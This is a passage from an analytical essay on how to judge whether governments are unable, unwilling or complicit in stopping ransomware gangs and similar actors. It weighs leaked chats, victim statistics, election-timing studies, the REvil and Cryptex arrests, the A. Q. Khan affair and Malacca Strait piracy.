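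The agency disclosed more of its evidence when it named another suspect. The National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) says that Yakubets's deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, took part in attacks using LockBit, another gang's ransomware, and that investigators learned this from data in LockBit's systems. This is much better evidence than an anonymous boast, but it concerns what Ryzhenkov did, not who asked him to do it.

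### Forged, partial and missing records

Anyone who leaks a gang's messages probably has a grievance against it and could alter them. It would be very difficult to invent years of quarrels, invoices and technical problems that matched the dates of known attacks, but easy to insert or delete a few lines. Researchers can therefore show that an archive is broadly genuine without showing that a particular sentence in it, such as one about the GRU, is genuine. This matters a great deal for grading a state, because the case for level 6 or 7 may depend on a handful of messages.

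Genuine records are usually one-sided as well. The Russian chats contain what criminals told each other about officials, not what officials wrote to their superiors. Professor's messages to his colleagues could have been the same whether an officer reported him as a valuable source or kept quiet about him and pocketed the money. Records from inside the intelligence service would be better evidence of which happened, but outsiders very rarely see them.

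Leaks also come from an unrepresentative set of groups. Conti and i-Soon had many staff and kept written records, so one unhappy person could expose a great deal. A small gang that takes its instructions in person from one intelligence officer may leave nothing to leak, so the public record may understate how often states give orders. Journalists and analysts also pay most attention to leaks that mention spies, which biases the record in the other direction. One therefore cannot use Conti to estimate how many Russian gangs work for the state.

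Records seized by police could reduce this bias, since investigators tend to choose gangs for the damage they do, whether or not their employees are disloyal. But the police decide which records to publish, and they may hold back the best evidence of a state's involvement to protect their sources.

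## Statistical studies of victims and timing

Most gangs' internal messages have never leaked, but researchers can still study the gangs through their victims. Ransomware gangs name many of their victims, and newspapers and security companies report others. If officials were steering a gang, its victims should differ in some way from those that criminals seeking only money would choose, but it is hard to know which victims those would be.

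### Sparing victims at home

*Hand and Glove* (Bund 2025), a paper for the German policy institute SWP, compares how often hackers in different countries attack domestic targets, using EuRepoC, the incident database that Interface also drew on. Of the incidents that analysts had traced to Russia, only 3.6 per cent had targets in Russia. The domestic share was about 7 per cent for China, roughly 30 per cent for the United States and roughly 50 per cent for EU member states. Bund interprets the Russian figure as part of a "social contract" in which the security agencies shield criminals from prosecution and extradition, and the criminals leave Russian targets alone and occasionally do jobs for the state.

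The percentages are weaker evidence of such a bargain than they look. Russia produces about 2 per cent of the world's economic output and the United States about a quarter, so hackers who chose victims by wealth alone would produce figures not far from Bund's for both countries. The European figure is harder to explain this way. EuRepoC also includes state operations, which make up 29 per cent of its records, and intelligence officers mostly hack foreigners regardless of what local criminals do. It also relies on public reporting, and a Russian company robbed by a Russian gang may never disclose the attack.

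The malware itself is better evidence, because it shows that attackers deliberately spare some countries. According to the security journalist Brian Krebs, virtually all ransomware strains check a Windows computer's keyboard languages before installing, and quit if they find Russian, Ukrainian or certain others. Ryuk, the Trickbot gang's ransomware, deletes itself if it seems to be on a Russian system. In *Try This One Weird Trick Russian Hackers Hate* (2021), Krebs explains how to add a Russian keyboard as a simple defence.

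The gangs have a good reason to avoid Russian victims even without a deal with the Kremlin. Schneier (2021), in *Adding a Russian Keyboard to Protect against Ransomware*, quotes Krebs's explanation that the Russian authorities generally don't investigate a local hacker until somebody in Russia files a complaint. A gang with no Russian victims therefore generally avoids investigation. This requires only that the police ignore foreign victims, which is level 3.

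The list of languages that one ransomware strain avoids is also better explained by fear of the police than by loyalty to the government. Nershi and Grossman (2022), in *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks*, reproduce its 17 keyboard settings, and all but Syrian Arabic are for languages used in the former Soviet Union. The list includes Ukrainian and Georgian, although Russia had fought both countries by the time Krebs published it in 2021, and criminals who wanted to please the Kremlin are unlikely to have chosen to protect Ukrainian companies. The list seems to reflect where gang members live or have relatives.

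### How much crime a country produces

A country can also attract suspicion simply because many hackers work there. Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index*, measured this by surveying 92 professionals who track cybercriminals. For each of five kinds of profit-driven cybercrime, such as extortion or scams, each expert could name up to five countries as the main sources. They rated each country they named from 1 to 10 for the impact of the crimes and for the offenders' professionalism and technical skill. A country's score for one kind of crime is its average rating, multiplied by the share of experts who named it, multiplied by ten. If half of the experts named a country and gave it an average of 8, it would score 40 out of 100.

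Russia came first overall with 58, followed by Ukraine with 36, China with 28 and the United States with 25. North Korea was seventh with 11, just ahead of the United Kingdom with 9. A high volume of cybercrime is not a sign of government involvement, because a country can produce a great deal of it while its police work hard to stop it, which is level 1 or 2. Ukraine and the United States both ranked above North Korea, and Nershi and Grossman point out that Ukraine has taken part in international investigations that led to the arrest of prominent ransomware suspects.

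The volume of crime from a country depends heavily on factors that have little to do with its government's attitude. Nershi and Grossman attribute the prominence of Russia and Eastern Europe partly to lax policing, but also to universities that train many good programmers and a shortage of well-paid jobs for them. To infer anything about the government from volume, one would have to estimate how much crime to expect from a country with those skills and wages, then check whether the actual amount was higher. Even a clear excess might only mean that the police were underfunded.

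Bruce and colleagues told the experts who scored countries for the index to leave out state hackers, but they accept that the scores may include criminals whom officials protect. North Korea's place in the top ten suggests that the experts could not always separate state hackers from criminals, since the country's best-known thieves work for the government. The scores also reflect where the experts come from, as 66 of the 92 were from Europe or North America.

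### Attacks before elections

The timing of attacks is a more direct test of whether politics influences them. Ransomware gangs don't choose when foreign countries hold elections, so if Russia-based gangs attack more before elections and other gangs don't, the difference would be hard to explain by greed alone. Nershi and Grossman, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on abuse of the internet, looked for this pattern.

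In "double extortion", a gang locks and steals a victim's files, then threatens to publish them on its "leak site". Nershi and Grossman collected victims' names from these sites between October 2021 and May 2022 and added a security company's records. The combined data covers May 2019 to May 2022 and lists 4,194 victims of 55 gangs, across 102 countries. Eight gangs that they classed as Russia-based accounted for 1,910 of the victims.

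The United States had 59 per cent of the Russia-based gangs' victims and 45 per cent of the other gangs' victims. Nershi and Grossman had also predicted that the Russia-based gangs would hit wealthier companies, reasoning that state connections would give the gangs more resources. They found no sign of this among the victims for which they had financial data.

For the election test, they used the six countries with the most victims: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Italy. They counted attacks in each country on each day from February 2020 to April 2022 and fitted this model:

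*attacks that day = country level + month level + β × (1 if an election is near, otherwise 0) + error*

The country level allows for some countries always suffering more attacks, and the month level allows for worldwide rises and falls. β is the number of extra attacks per day before an election. A second version of the model records only whether a country had at least one attack that day, so β is the change in the probability of an attack. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) in brackets.

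| Period before the election | Extra attacks a day, Russia-based gangs | Extra attacks a day, other gangs | Added chance of any attack that day, Russia-based gangs | Added chance of any attack that day, other gangs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.27 (0.10) | 0.21 (0.22) | 6.9 points (3.3) | 4.5 points (3.9) |
| Two months | 0.41 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.16) | 10.2 points (2.5) | 2.6 points (2.8) |
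| Three months | 0.42 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.12) | 9.3 points (2.1) | 0.9 points (2.3) |

All six estimates for the Russia-based gangs are statistically significant, and none of the six for the other gangs is. The three-month result is a count, equivalent to about 37 extra victims over 90 days, although the paper describes it as a 41.6 per cent higher chance of an attack. The chance of at least one attack rose by 9.3 percentage points. Nershi told SC Media (*Research bolsters evidence of potential connection between ransomware groups and Russian government*) that the two sets of gangs behaved similarly five and six months before elections, and that the Russia-based gangs' attacks began to increase about four months before.

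### What might explain the rise

Nershi and Grossman considered three explanations: the gangs might have been trying to damage election systems, trying to cause general chaos, or reusing tools from other work. In the third, "spillover" explanation, the Russian government hires hackers to break into foreign networks before an election, and the hackers use what they have found to rob companies in their spare time.

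To choose between these explanations, Nershi and Grossman looked at which kinds of victim became more common. Attacks on government bodies increased only slightly, by about 0.03 a day in the last month. Attacks on media, finance, energy and utilities, which an attacker trying to cause chaos might choose, did not increase and were lower than usual over the three months. Most of the increase was in attacks on other victims, which they took as tentative support for spillover. They concluded that Russia has "loose ties" with the gangs, which work independently but sometimes do favours for the government in return for safety.

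If spillover explains the rise, the rise does not put the ransomware itself at a high level of state responsibility. Russia would be at level 7 for the break-ins it commissioned, but the ransomware attacks would be private crimes that it ignored. The sector test can't really establish spillover, though, because attacks on ordinary businesses would also rise if the gangs were simply growing.

There are several reasons to doubt that elections caused the rise. One is that the other gangs' attacks also increased, though not by a statistically significant amount, so the two sets of gangs need to be compared directly. If the estimates are treated as independent, the difference between the two sets over three months is about 0.24 attacks a day with a standard error of 0.18, which could easily be chance. The difference in the probability of any attack is stronger evidence, at 8.4 percentage points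 with a standard error of about 3. But both calculations use standard errors that Nershi and Grossman clustered by country, and such errors tend to be too small when there are only six countries.

There were also only five elections, because the United Kingdom held no national election in the period. Canada and Germany voted six days apart. In Italy, parliament chose a president, so hackers had no public vote to disrupt. The three months before the French vote included the invasion of Ukraine. The result therefore depends heavily on the American election of November 2020, and the United States had more than half of all the victims.

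Ordinary growth in attacks could also look like an election effect in the model. Suppose Russia-based gangs doubled their attacks everywhere in one month. A country that normally had two attacks a day would gain two more a day, while a country that had one every ten days would gain only 0.1 a day. The month level adds the same number to every country, so it can't account for both increases. If the first country happened to be holding an election, much of the difference would be counted as an effect of the election. Something like this may have happened in 2020, because Conti, one of the most prolific Russia-based gangs, appeared that July, four months before the US election. Repeating the analysis without the United States would be a simple check.

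The leak-site data are incomplete because a victim who pays quickly may never be listed, so a rise in listed victims can mean more attacks or more refusals to pay. Assigning gangs to countries also requires judgement, and the comparison group of 47 gangs includes those of unknown origin. Some of these may well be Russian, which would make the real difference larger than the measured one. Many gangs also rent their ransomware to outside "affiliates" who carry out the attacks, and a Russian gang's affiliates could live in any country.

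### Invasion and holidays

Nershi and Grossman later revised the paper, and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Assessing Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* summarises the new results. The rise was significant one and two months before the two weeks around an election. The summary adds that companies which left Russia or suspended business there after the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to suffer ransomware attacks in the following months, possibly in retaliation. This is suggestive, but patriotic criminals could have chosen those companies without any prompting. The companies were also often large and Western, like the gangs' usual victims.

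The number of daily attacks fell after the invasion, and the summary suggests that Russia might have enlisted the hackers for its war. But the war could also have disrupted their business without anyone being enlisted, because Russian and Ukrainian criminals had worked together. Both a rise in attacks before elections and a fall during a war can count as evidence for the theory of state influence, which is a problem for the theory. A test is more persuasive when the researcher says beforehand which result would count against the theory.

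Few other researchers have tried to repeat or improve on this work. Binding Hook's *The Forgotten War* (2025) complains that scholars of cyber conflict have largely ignored ransomware. Nershi has continued with a larger dataset of 13,250 attacks in 17 countries between 2020 and 2025. In a talk, *Three Models of State Control over Cybercriminal Proxies*, Nershi used the dates of attacks to distinguish kinds of relationship with a state:

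- Russian-linked gangs were less active during Russian holidays, which Nershi interprets as a sign of criminals who have a safe haven but run their own affairs.
- North Korean-linked attacks fell on the Kim family's birthdays and mostly hit South Koreans, which Nershi takes as a sign of state direction.
- An Iranian-linked group began its attacks days after a major escalation between Iran and Israel, continued through religious holidays and mostly hit Israelis. Nershi describes this as cyber warfare mobilised by a conflict.

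A drop in activity on national holidays is good evidence of where attackers live but weaker evidence of whom they work for, because Russian intelligence officers presumably take Russian holidays too. Nershi reads such a drop as a sign of independence in Russia and of state direction in North Korea, so the distinction must rest on other evidence, probably mainly the choice of victims, along with what is already known about North Korea. The Iranian case is more informative, since a gang that starts work days after a military crisis and continues through Iranian holidays doesn't look like an ordinary business. However, it is only one group, and angry volunteers might behave the same way.

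### Predicting which governments use proxies

Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, proposed working out which governments would find it worthwhile to use outside hackers at all before looking at any particular attack. Investigators often ask who benefits from an attack, but so many governments have a motive for so many attacks that this question can easily lead investigators to accuse an innocent one.

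The argument treats a government as an employer with an unusual problem. It uses outsiders so that it can deny involvement, but the more it helps them, the more easily others can connect it to the attack. Outsiders are therefore a good choice only if they need little help. This depends on whether they are skilled and whether they share the government's aims:

| | Hackers share the government's aims | Hackers oppose the government's aims |
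|---|---|---|
| **Skilled** | The government need only refrain from prosecuting or extraditing them | It must bribe or threaten them, which leaves more evidence |
| **Unskilled** | It must give them a lot of help, which is risky | There is little reason to use them |

Governments also have less reason to use outsiders against a well-defended target, because the outsiders would need so much support that the government could as easily do the job itself. A government with no skilled hackers of its own is an exception, and may have to hire mercenaries. Canfil concluded that governments have good reason to delegate in fewer situations than most people assume, and that investigators should be most confident when a government is in one of those situations and the forensic evidence also points to it.

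This should reduce false accusations, but it is least helpful in the case that matters most here. When hackers are skilled and sympathetic, the government in Canfil's model gets what it wants simply by not arresting anyone. Its policy then looks exactly like level 3, and the model can't be used to distinguish a government that chose this as a strategy from one that doesn't care. The inputs are also partly guesswork: Canfil suggests estimating hackers' nationalism from opinion polls and intelligence, and concedes that the value a government places on its aims is largely subjective.

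Akoto (2022), in *Accountability and cyber conflict*, argues that governments avoid proxies when they are likely to be held accountable at home for using them. In the Modern War Institute's *Hackers for Hire*, Akoto reports that data on more than a hundred hacker groups support this. The restraint is strong where voters can punish the government and much weaker where only parliaments or regulators can. Both findings could help an analyst decide how suspicious to be at the outset. But the data cover only known proxies, and a government that fears its voters has more reason to hide the ones it uses.

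### A worked estimate

An analyst can use Bayes's rule, a standard formula for updating a belief, to work out how much these patterns should change the odds between two explanations. The analyst estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation, then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Evidence that is almost certain under both explanations barely changes the odds, however striking it looks.

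Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a government is ignoring a ransomware gang (level 3) or encouraging it (level 4), and initially thinks the two are equally likely. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if "ignored" | Chance if "encouraged" | Ratio | Resulting estimate for "encouraged" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
| The gang spares victims at home | 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 51% |
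| Its attacks rise before foreign elections | 20% | 40% | 2 | 68% |

Sparing domestic victims changes the estimate by about one percentage point, because a gang that the government merely ignores has almost as much reason to avoid annoying the local police as one with closer state ties. Election timing changes it much more, because a gang that cares only about money has less reason to time its attacks to foreign elections. But an analyst who treated 68 per cent as proof would still be wrong about one time in three.

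The second ratio is also easy to overstate. Criminals may seek favour with a government that has asked them for nothing, as Conti's leaders may have done when they declared their allegiance to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. A rise might also come from a growing gang or from victims who have stopped paying. If these possibilities increase the chance of a rise under "ignored" from 20 to 30 per cent, the final estimate falls from 68 to 58 per cent. The starting probability matters just as much. An analyst who began at 20 per cent for "encouraged", perhaps after applying Canfil's reasoning, would reach only 35 per cent using the numbers in the table.

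The calculation also assumes only two possibilities. If officials were secretly suggesting targets (level 6), attacks might well rise before elections, so the same evidence would support that explanation too.

Evidence that a gang spares domestic victims is more useful for telling level 3 from level 2. Such a gang presumably believes that the local police could catch it, which weakens any claim by the government that they can't. Suppose that 90 per cent of gangs would spare domestic victims if the government ignored them, but only 40 per cent would if it was unable to act. An analyst who began with even odds and then saw a gang spare domestic victims would put the chance that the government was ignoring it at 69 per cent.

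## How governments act when asked to stop an operation

Statistics on victims can suggest that a gang fears the local police. A foreign government can test those police more directly by asking them to arrest someone. Healey's imagined presidential call is such a request, but a request is a better test if it includes evidence, such as names and server addresses, and asks for something outsiders can check, such as an arrest. Without evidence, the host state can truthfully answer that it doesn't know whom to arrest.

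### What each reply shows

In the simplest version of the test, a government unable to stop the operation accepts help, an unwilling one stalls, and a complicit one warns the suspects. But each response could have other explanations.

A government that wants a gang to keep operating can still accept foreign trainers and new computers, so accepting help is weak evidence that it wants to stop the gang. What happens after it receives the help it asked for is better evidence. Suppose the police said they couldn't trace the gang without a forensic laboratory. If the gang is still working from the same city a year after a donor built one, the lack of a laboratory was probably not the main problem.

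Honest governments are sometimes slow to act too. A judge may refuse a warrant because the foreign intelligence behind it is secret, and some ministries take months to answer any letter. Delay counts against a government mainly when its police handle similar domestic complaints quickly.

A warning to the suspects seems more damning, but even an official one doesn't establish level 4, since tip-offs also fit level 3. If a gang wipes its servers the day after a request arrives, somebody in the host government probably told it, but that person could be a minister following a policy or a detective who sells information. The requesting government could narrow down the source by giving each agency a different server address and seeing which server the gang abandons. It might lose the evidence for good, so it should try this first on a suspect it is willing to lose.

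If the government makes the arrest, it had the means to do so. But the arrest doesn't show what the government was doing before the request. It may have been helping the gang until the previous week.

### Russia and REvil

In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which supplies roughly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. In early July a gang called REvil attacked Kaseya, a Florida software company, and through it an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 other businesses. Joe Biden telephoned Vladimir Putin a week later. Biden told journalists that Russia should act whenever the United States supplied enough detail to identify the people responsible (Miller and Tucker, 2021, *Biden tells Putin Russia must crack down on cybercriminals*). That condition made the request a fair test of a government that might not know who the hackers were.

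The two governments immediately disagreed about whether the United States had asked Russia to act. The Kremlin's summary of the call said that American agencies had made no requests in the past month. CyberScoop's *Biden again urges Putin to disrupt ransomware gangs operating inside Russia* (2021) quotes a senior White House official as replying that the United States had relayed multiple, specific requests. Both statements could be true if the Americans had used a diplomatic channel and the Russians were counting only formal requests from law enforcement. A government that wants a refusal to count as evidence should therefore keep a dated record of what it sent and to whom, and be ready to publish it.

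On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had detained 14 members of REvil. According to Krebs on Security (2022), it searched more than two dozen addresses and seized 20 expensive cars, 426 million roubles (about $5.5 million) and smaller sums in dollars and euros. The FSB said it had acted on an appeal from the American authorities, who had given information about the gang's leader. It also said it had identified every member of the gang, according to *Russia detains REvil ransomware hackers after notification from US*, by the Russian state news agency TASS. Even if the FSB was exaggerating, Russia could no longer claim level 2 for REvil.

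Russia's motive for the arrests is less clear. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), the official credited diplomacy and information that the United States had shared, and said that one of the detained men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. But Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border at the time, and hackers disrupted Ukrainian websites on the day of the arrests. Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) reports that some observers found the timing convenient and thought Russia could have made the arrests months earlier. The official said that the American government saw no connection with Ukraine, but would not speak to the Kremlin's motives. Russia also gave up little by making the arrests, because REvil had already shut down in 2021.

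The trials took much longer, and only eight of the 14 detainees appeared in court. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to four and a half to six years for hacking and money laundering, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. The other four received five years in June 2025 but were released because the court counted the time they had already spent in custody. The court convicted them of trafficking in stolen card data, mostly from American victims, and confiscated money and cars from two of them. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) notes that their case was unrelated to the gang's ransomware attacks.

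The arrests seem to have been more than a show, because the men were not freed until almost three and a half years after the raids. The choice of charges is more suspicious, because it spared the court from condemning ransomware attacks on foreigners. However, Russian prosecutors would have needed evidence from American companies to prove those attacks, and it must have been hard to get after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia was clearly able to act against REvil and was willing to do so for a while. Nothing in the case suggests that officials had directed the gang, and if they had, they would have had good reason to keep its members out of court.

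### Enforcement after Operation Endgame

In May 2024 the European police agency Europol announced Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the malware, servers and payment services that ransomware gangs rely on. That September, American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex and two related services. The US government alleges that the three had laundered more than $1 billion. About a week later Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles serious crimes, opened its own case. It said it had arrested nearly 100 people and seized roubles worth $16 million.

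Recorded Future argues that nobody could have prepared such a large, multi-region operation in a week, so the Russian authorities had probably been watching the network for some time. If so, they knew about Cryptex and could have closed it, but waited until foreign pressure made leaving it open embarrassing. That would be level 3, followed by a late move towards level 1.

The senior figures of Conti and Trickbot fared much better. German police announced that the EU's most-wanted list now included Vitalii Kovalev and three other Trickbot members. By October 2025 Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them, although the security services knew who Kovalev was.

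This contrast is strong evidence of capacity. A state that can detain 100 suspects across several regions can surely find one man on a wanted list, if he is in the country. The REvil arrests had already shown that the FSB could find hackers too, even if money-changers are easier to catch because they have offices and handle cash. Level 2 is therefore very unlikely for Conti and Trickbot.

Selective enforcement is much weaker evidence that the state directs the people it spares. Recorded Future's explanation is that Conti's leaders gave the intelligence services useful information while Cryptex supplied only money, which made Cryptex expendable. But there are other ways for a gang to avoid arrest:

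- **Bribes.** A gang can pay individual officers to leave it alone. Messieh (2024), in *Take the bribe but watch your back*, describes a Russian security officer who went to prison for taking hackers' money.
- **Political friends.** A researcher told of a member of the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, flying to Dubai on private planes with members of Conti. Recorded Future infers that he was probably protecting them.
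- **Rival agencies.** Some Conti members thought that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware, while the police were on the same side as the Americans. The Investigative Committee, not the FSB, led the Cryptex case.

None of these requires an official to choose a victim. Messieh reads the officer's imprisonment as a sign that the Kremlin was guarding its protection racket rather than cracking down on cybercrime. The imprisonment could also mean that the officer was selling protection the leadership had never approved, but in both readings some of the protection was for sale.

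Recorded Future's explanation is also hard to disprove, because an analyst can call anyone Russia arrests expendable and anyone it spares useful. In July 2024, for example, Russian media reported the arrest of a Trickbot member whom German police had listed two months earlier. Recorded Future counts even this arrest as damage control, not as part of a real campaign against the gang. A fairer test would rank the gangs by usefulness before the next arrests.

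The company made one testable prediction in October 2025, which was that Russia would mostly target minor enablers, such as brokers who turn cryptocurrency into cash, over the next six to twelve months. The Moscow Times' *FSB Raids Moscow City Crypto Exchanges Accused of Laundering Stolen Cash* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FSB raided illegal cryptocurrency exchanges in Moscow's financial district and arrested more than 20 people. The raids fit the prediction, but the FSB could have raided the exchanges simply because they were easy to find, and there is no sign that it was responding to a foreign request.

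Ukraine is a useful comparison because it has acted against a network that included former Conti members. *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the operation, which Ukraine announced in November 2026, in the fifth year of full-scale war. Working with the FBI, Ukrainian police searched 66 places and arrested four suspected leaders of the network, which had allegedly extorted $40.5 million from 28 companies. American officials reportedly took part in the searches. Ukraine has obvious reasons to please Washington, but Healey's levels are based on what a government does, whatever its motive, so this is level 1 conduct.

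### A. Q. Khan and the "rogue" explanation

A government can also answer a complaint by blaming its own employee. Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. From the 1980s he also sold the centrifuges used for enrichment, or designs and parts for them, to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In late 2003 Pakistan acknowledged that it was investigating scientists at the laboratory, according to *Nuclear Watch Pakistan* from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. On 4 February 2004 Khan said on television that he had acted "only for personal financial gain and not as Pakistani state policy" (quoted in Sethi, 2017, *Nuclear Proliferation from Pakistan*). President Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

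If we extend Healey's scale from cyber forces to a state laboratory, the confession amounted to a claim of level 8, but much of the evidence does not fit that claim. In a chapter on the U.S. Department of Defense website, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais describes about 50 active members of the network, who worked through companies in Dubai, Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa. But he also finds signs that generals and presidents were involved, despite written assurances that Pakistan gave the United States in 1984 and 1990.

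The evidence is fullest for Iran. President Zia-ul-Haq seems to have approved limited nuclear cooperation, and the two countries' atomic energy agencies signed a secret agreement in 1987. According to several former officials, General Mirza Aslam Beg, who commanded the army from 1988 to 1991, tried in 1991 to persuade Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif to undertake large-scale nuclear cooperation with Iran. Other sources told Tertrais that the civilian leaders refused. Iran still received parts for 500 used centrifuges in 1994 and 1995, when Benazir Bhutto was prime minister.

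Most of the witnesses had something to hide. Khan said Beg had explicitly authorised the transfers, and Beg denied it. Bhutto said she learned of the army's offer from the Iranian leader Hashemi Rafsanjani and did not approve it. These accounts make it hard to choose between levels 8 and 9, and the scale adds to the difficulty because level 8 assumes that a country has one national leadership for a rogue official to disobey. If the army chief approved a sale and the prime minister didn't, the correct level depends on who was really running Pakistan.

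The evidence also varies by customer. Open Magazine's *The Paradoxical State*, a book review, reports that the Pakistani state arranged the 1994 deal with North Korea, in which Pakistan received missile technology. It attributes the later North Korean deals and the sales to Libya to Khan himself. An offer to Iraq in 1990, which the Iraqis suspected was a trap, also looks like private enterprise. Beg admired Iran, and Tertrais points out that it would have made little sense for him to help Iran's worst enemy build a bomb.

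So "rogue" was partly true, at least of the later sales, but the United States also had strong reasons to accept the word for all of them. In 2004 it needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005) notes that the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001, had called for long-term American support for Musharraf's government despite serious concerns about its nuclear record. A higher level of state responsibility would have implicated Musharraf personally. He had commanded the army since October 1998 and run the country since October 1999, and Tertrais dates shipments to Libya to 2000, 2001 and 2002.

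Washington could have pressed Pakistan on whether its leaders had approved Khan's exports by asking to interview him. The Congressional Research Service discussed reimposing sanctions or making aid conditional on access to him, but weighed both options against the need for Pakistan's cooperation on terrorism. A refusal to allow an interview would have been suspicious but not conclusive, because Khan knew the secrets of Pakistan's own nuclear weapons. Any nuclear state would hesitate to let foreigners question such a man, even if its leaders had not approved his exports.

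There was a reasonable case for leaving the matter there, because the most urgent aim was to stop the sales, and Musharraf could do that more easily if he didn't have to confess to anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2011) reports that Pakistan later strengthened its export laws and its checks on nuclear staff, but that instability had made some people doubt how long the reforms would last. The American response was a diplomatic choice rather than a finding, so it isn't evidence that Khan acted alone. The same problem affects any public grade of a host state's responsibility given by a government that needs that state's help.

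### Piracy in the Strait of Malacca

Healey cites piracy in the Strait of Malacca, the shipping lane between Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Sumatra, as an example of a problem that poorer governments can solve with help. He says attacks fell by 95 per cent. This matches the figures in Time's *How to Defeat Pirates* (2009), which reports 38 actual or attempted attacks in 2004 and two in 2008. But it is less clear that help from abroad caused the fall, or that the governments wanted much help.

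Raymond (2009), in *Piracy and Armed Robbery in the Malacca Strait*, gives a fuller series:

| Year | Reported attacks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 75 | Piracy peaked, and foreign pressure on Indonesia and Malaysia began |
| 2004 | 38 | Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore began coordinated sea patrols in July; a tsunami hit Sumatra in December |
| 2005 | 12 | A peace deal ended the war in Aceh in August; joint air patrols began in September |
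| 2007 | 7 | The patrols continued |

Attacks had already halved before the sea patrols started, and Raymond saw no immediate reduction afterwards. The largest later drop followed the tsunami, which devastated Aceh, the province at Sumatra's northern tip where many pirates probably lived. The peace deal may have helped keep the numbers low, because both the rebels and Indonesian soldiers there had been accused of piracy. The air patrols came too late to explain most of the fall in 2005. Critics called them superficial because the three countries flew eight sorties a week, when effective monitoring would have needed about 70. Raymond thinks they probably worked more by deterring pirates than by catching them.

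Indonesia lacked the means. Its navy had 114 ships, of which perhaps a quarter were fit for service at any time, and its chief of staff wanted 262 more. Yet Indonesia did not behave as the simple test predicts. It publicly denied the scale of the problem. When an American admiral suggested sending special forces in fast boats, Malaysia's prime minister replied that his country could look after its own area. Both countries accepted occasional contributions from states whose ships used the strait, but they resisted any permanent arrangement, which an Indonesian official feared would let in foreign forces.

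Indonesia's government was probably short of ships, had more urgent problems after the financial crisis of 1997, and distrusted foreign navies. An analyst applying the test mechanically would have overlooked this and put Indonesia at level 3 for refusing help. A government's answer to a request to patrol its waters depends as much on its attitude to sovereignty as on its attitude to pirates. An offer of radios, fuel or spare parts would have been a better test, because a government can accept these without letting foreign forces into its waters.

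Willingness to act also mattered. Time's account suggests that the three governments started cooperating when piracy threatened their trade and they began to fear that outside powers would intervene. They then achieved more with much the same navies. Before 2004, Indonesia was probably between levels 2 and 3, able to do more than it did but not everything other countries wanted.

More recent figures from the neighbouring Singapore Strait show the effect of enforcement more clearly. The two straits together had 108 incidents in 2025, up from 62 the year before, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of ReCAAP ISC, an anti-piracy information centre in Singapore. All but one were in the Singapore Strait, and Ships and Ports' *Singapore and Malacca Straits Record 108 Ship Robbery Incidents in 2025* places most of them in Indonesian waters. India Seatrade News (2026) reports that incidents fell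 sharply after a series of arrests in July and August. The decline lasted into the next year. ReCAAP ISC's *Half-Yearly Report 2026* counts 21 incidents from January to June 2026, against 80 in the same months of 2025. Most of the robbers were petty thieves, so this is weak evidence that arrests would stop an organised gang. But if arrests work that well, the authorities could perhaps have made them sooner.

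### Separating unable from unwilling

The table lists signs that a requesting government can look for. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in whether the host government encourages the operation, so most of the signs that rule out level 2 will not distinguish level 3 from level 4.

| What to observe | Level 2, unable | Level 3, ignoring | Level 4, encouraging | How a government can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
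| Similar crimes against local victims | Police usually fail to solve these too | Police solve them | Police solve them | Keep its successes quiet |
| Offers of equipment or training | Accepts them and makes more arrests | Declines them, or accepts them and changes nothing | As at level 3 | Feign incapacity: accept everything and always need more |
| Whom the police arrest | Whomever they can find | Nobody, or only people without protectors | Nobody, or only people without protectors | Stage arrests of minor figures or of a gang that has already stopped |
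| What happens to the suspects | A trial for the crimes in the request, if the evidence allows | Lesser charges or no trial | Release, perhaps with praise or a job | Hold them until foreign interest fades, then release them quietly |
| Access for foreign investigators | Allows it, unless sovereignty or secrets are at stake | Delays or refuses | Refuses | Allow a supervised interview with a prepared suspect |
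| What officials say about the attackers | Condemn them | Little or nothing | Praise them or excuse the attacks | Condemn them abroad and praise them at home |

Feigned incapacity is probably the hardest of these to sustain, because the government must also look weak to its own citizens. Comparing foreign and domestic cases, as Byman did with Yemen, is therefore the most useful check. Outsiders can often do this from newspapers and court records, but it works poorly in countries where the press cannot report on the police.

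Staged arrests are easier, since the host state chooses whom to arrest, when to do it and what is filmed. The requesting government can make them less useful to the host state by naming particular people in advance and then checking whether their group's attacks stop. This check can still mislead, because a gang may shut down for its own reasons, as REvil did, or reappear under a new name.

A government that has arrested suspects can later release them quietly, because arrests make headlines and verdicts years later usually don't. The requesting government's best defence is to ask every few months for the charges, the court dates and the suspects' whereabouts. Early release alone doesn't prove bad faith, because courts everywhere free people when the evidence is weak. Bad faith looks more likely if the requesting government supplied good evidence and prosecutors never used it.

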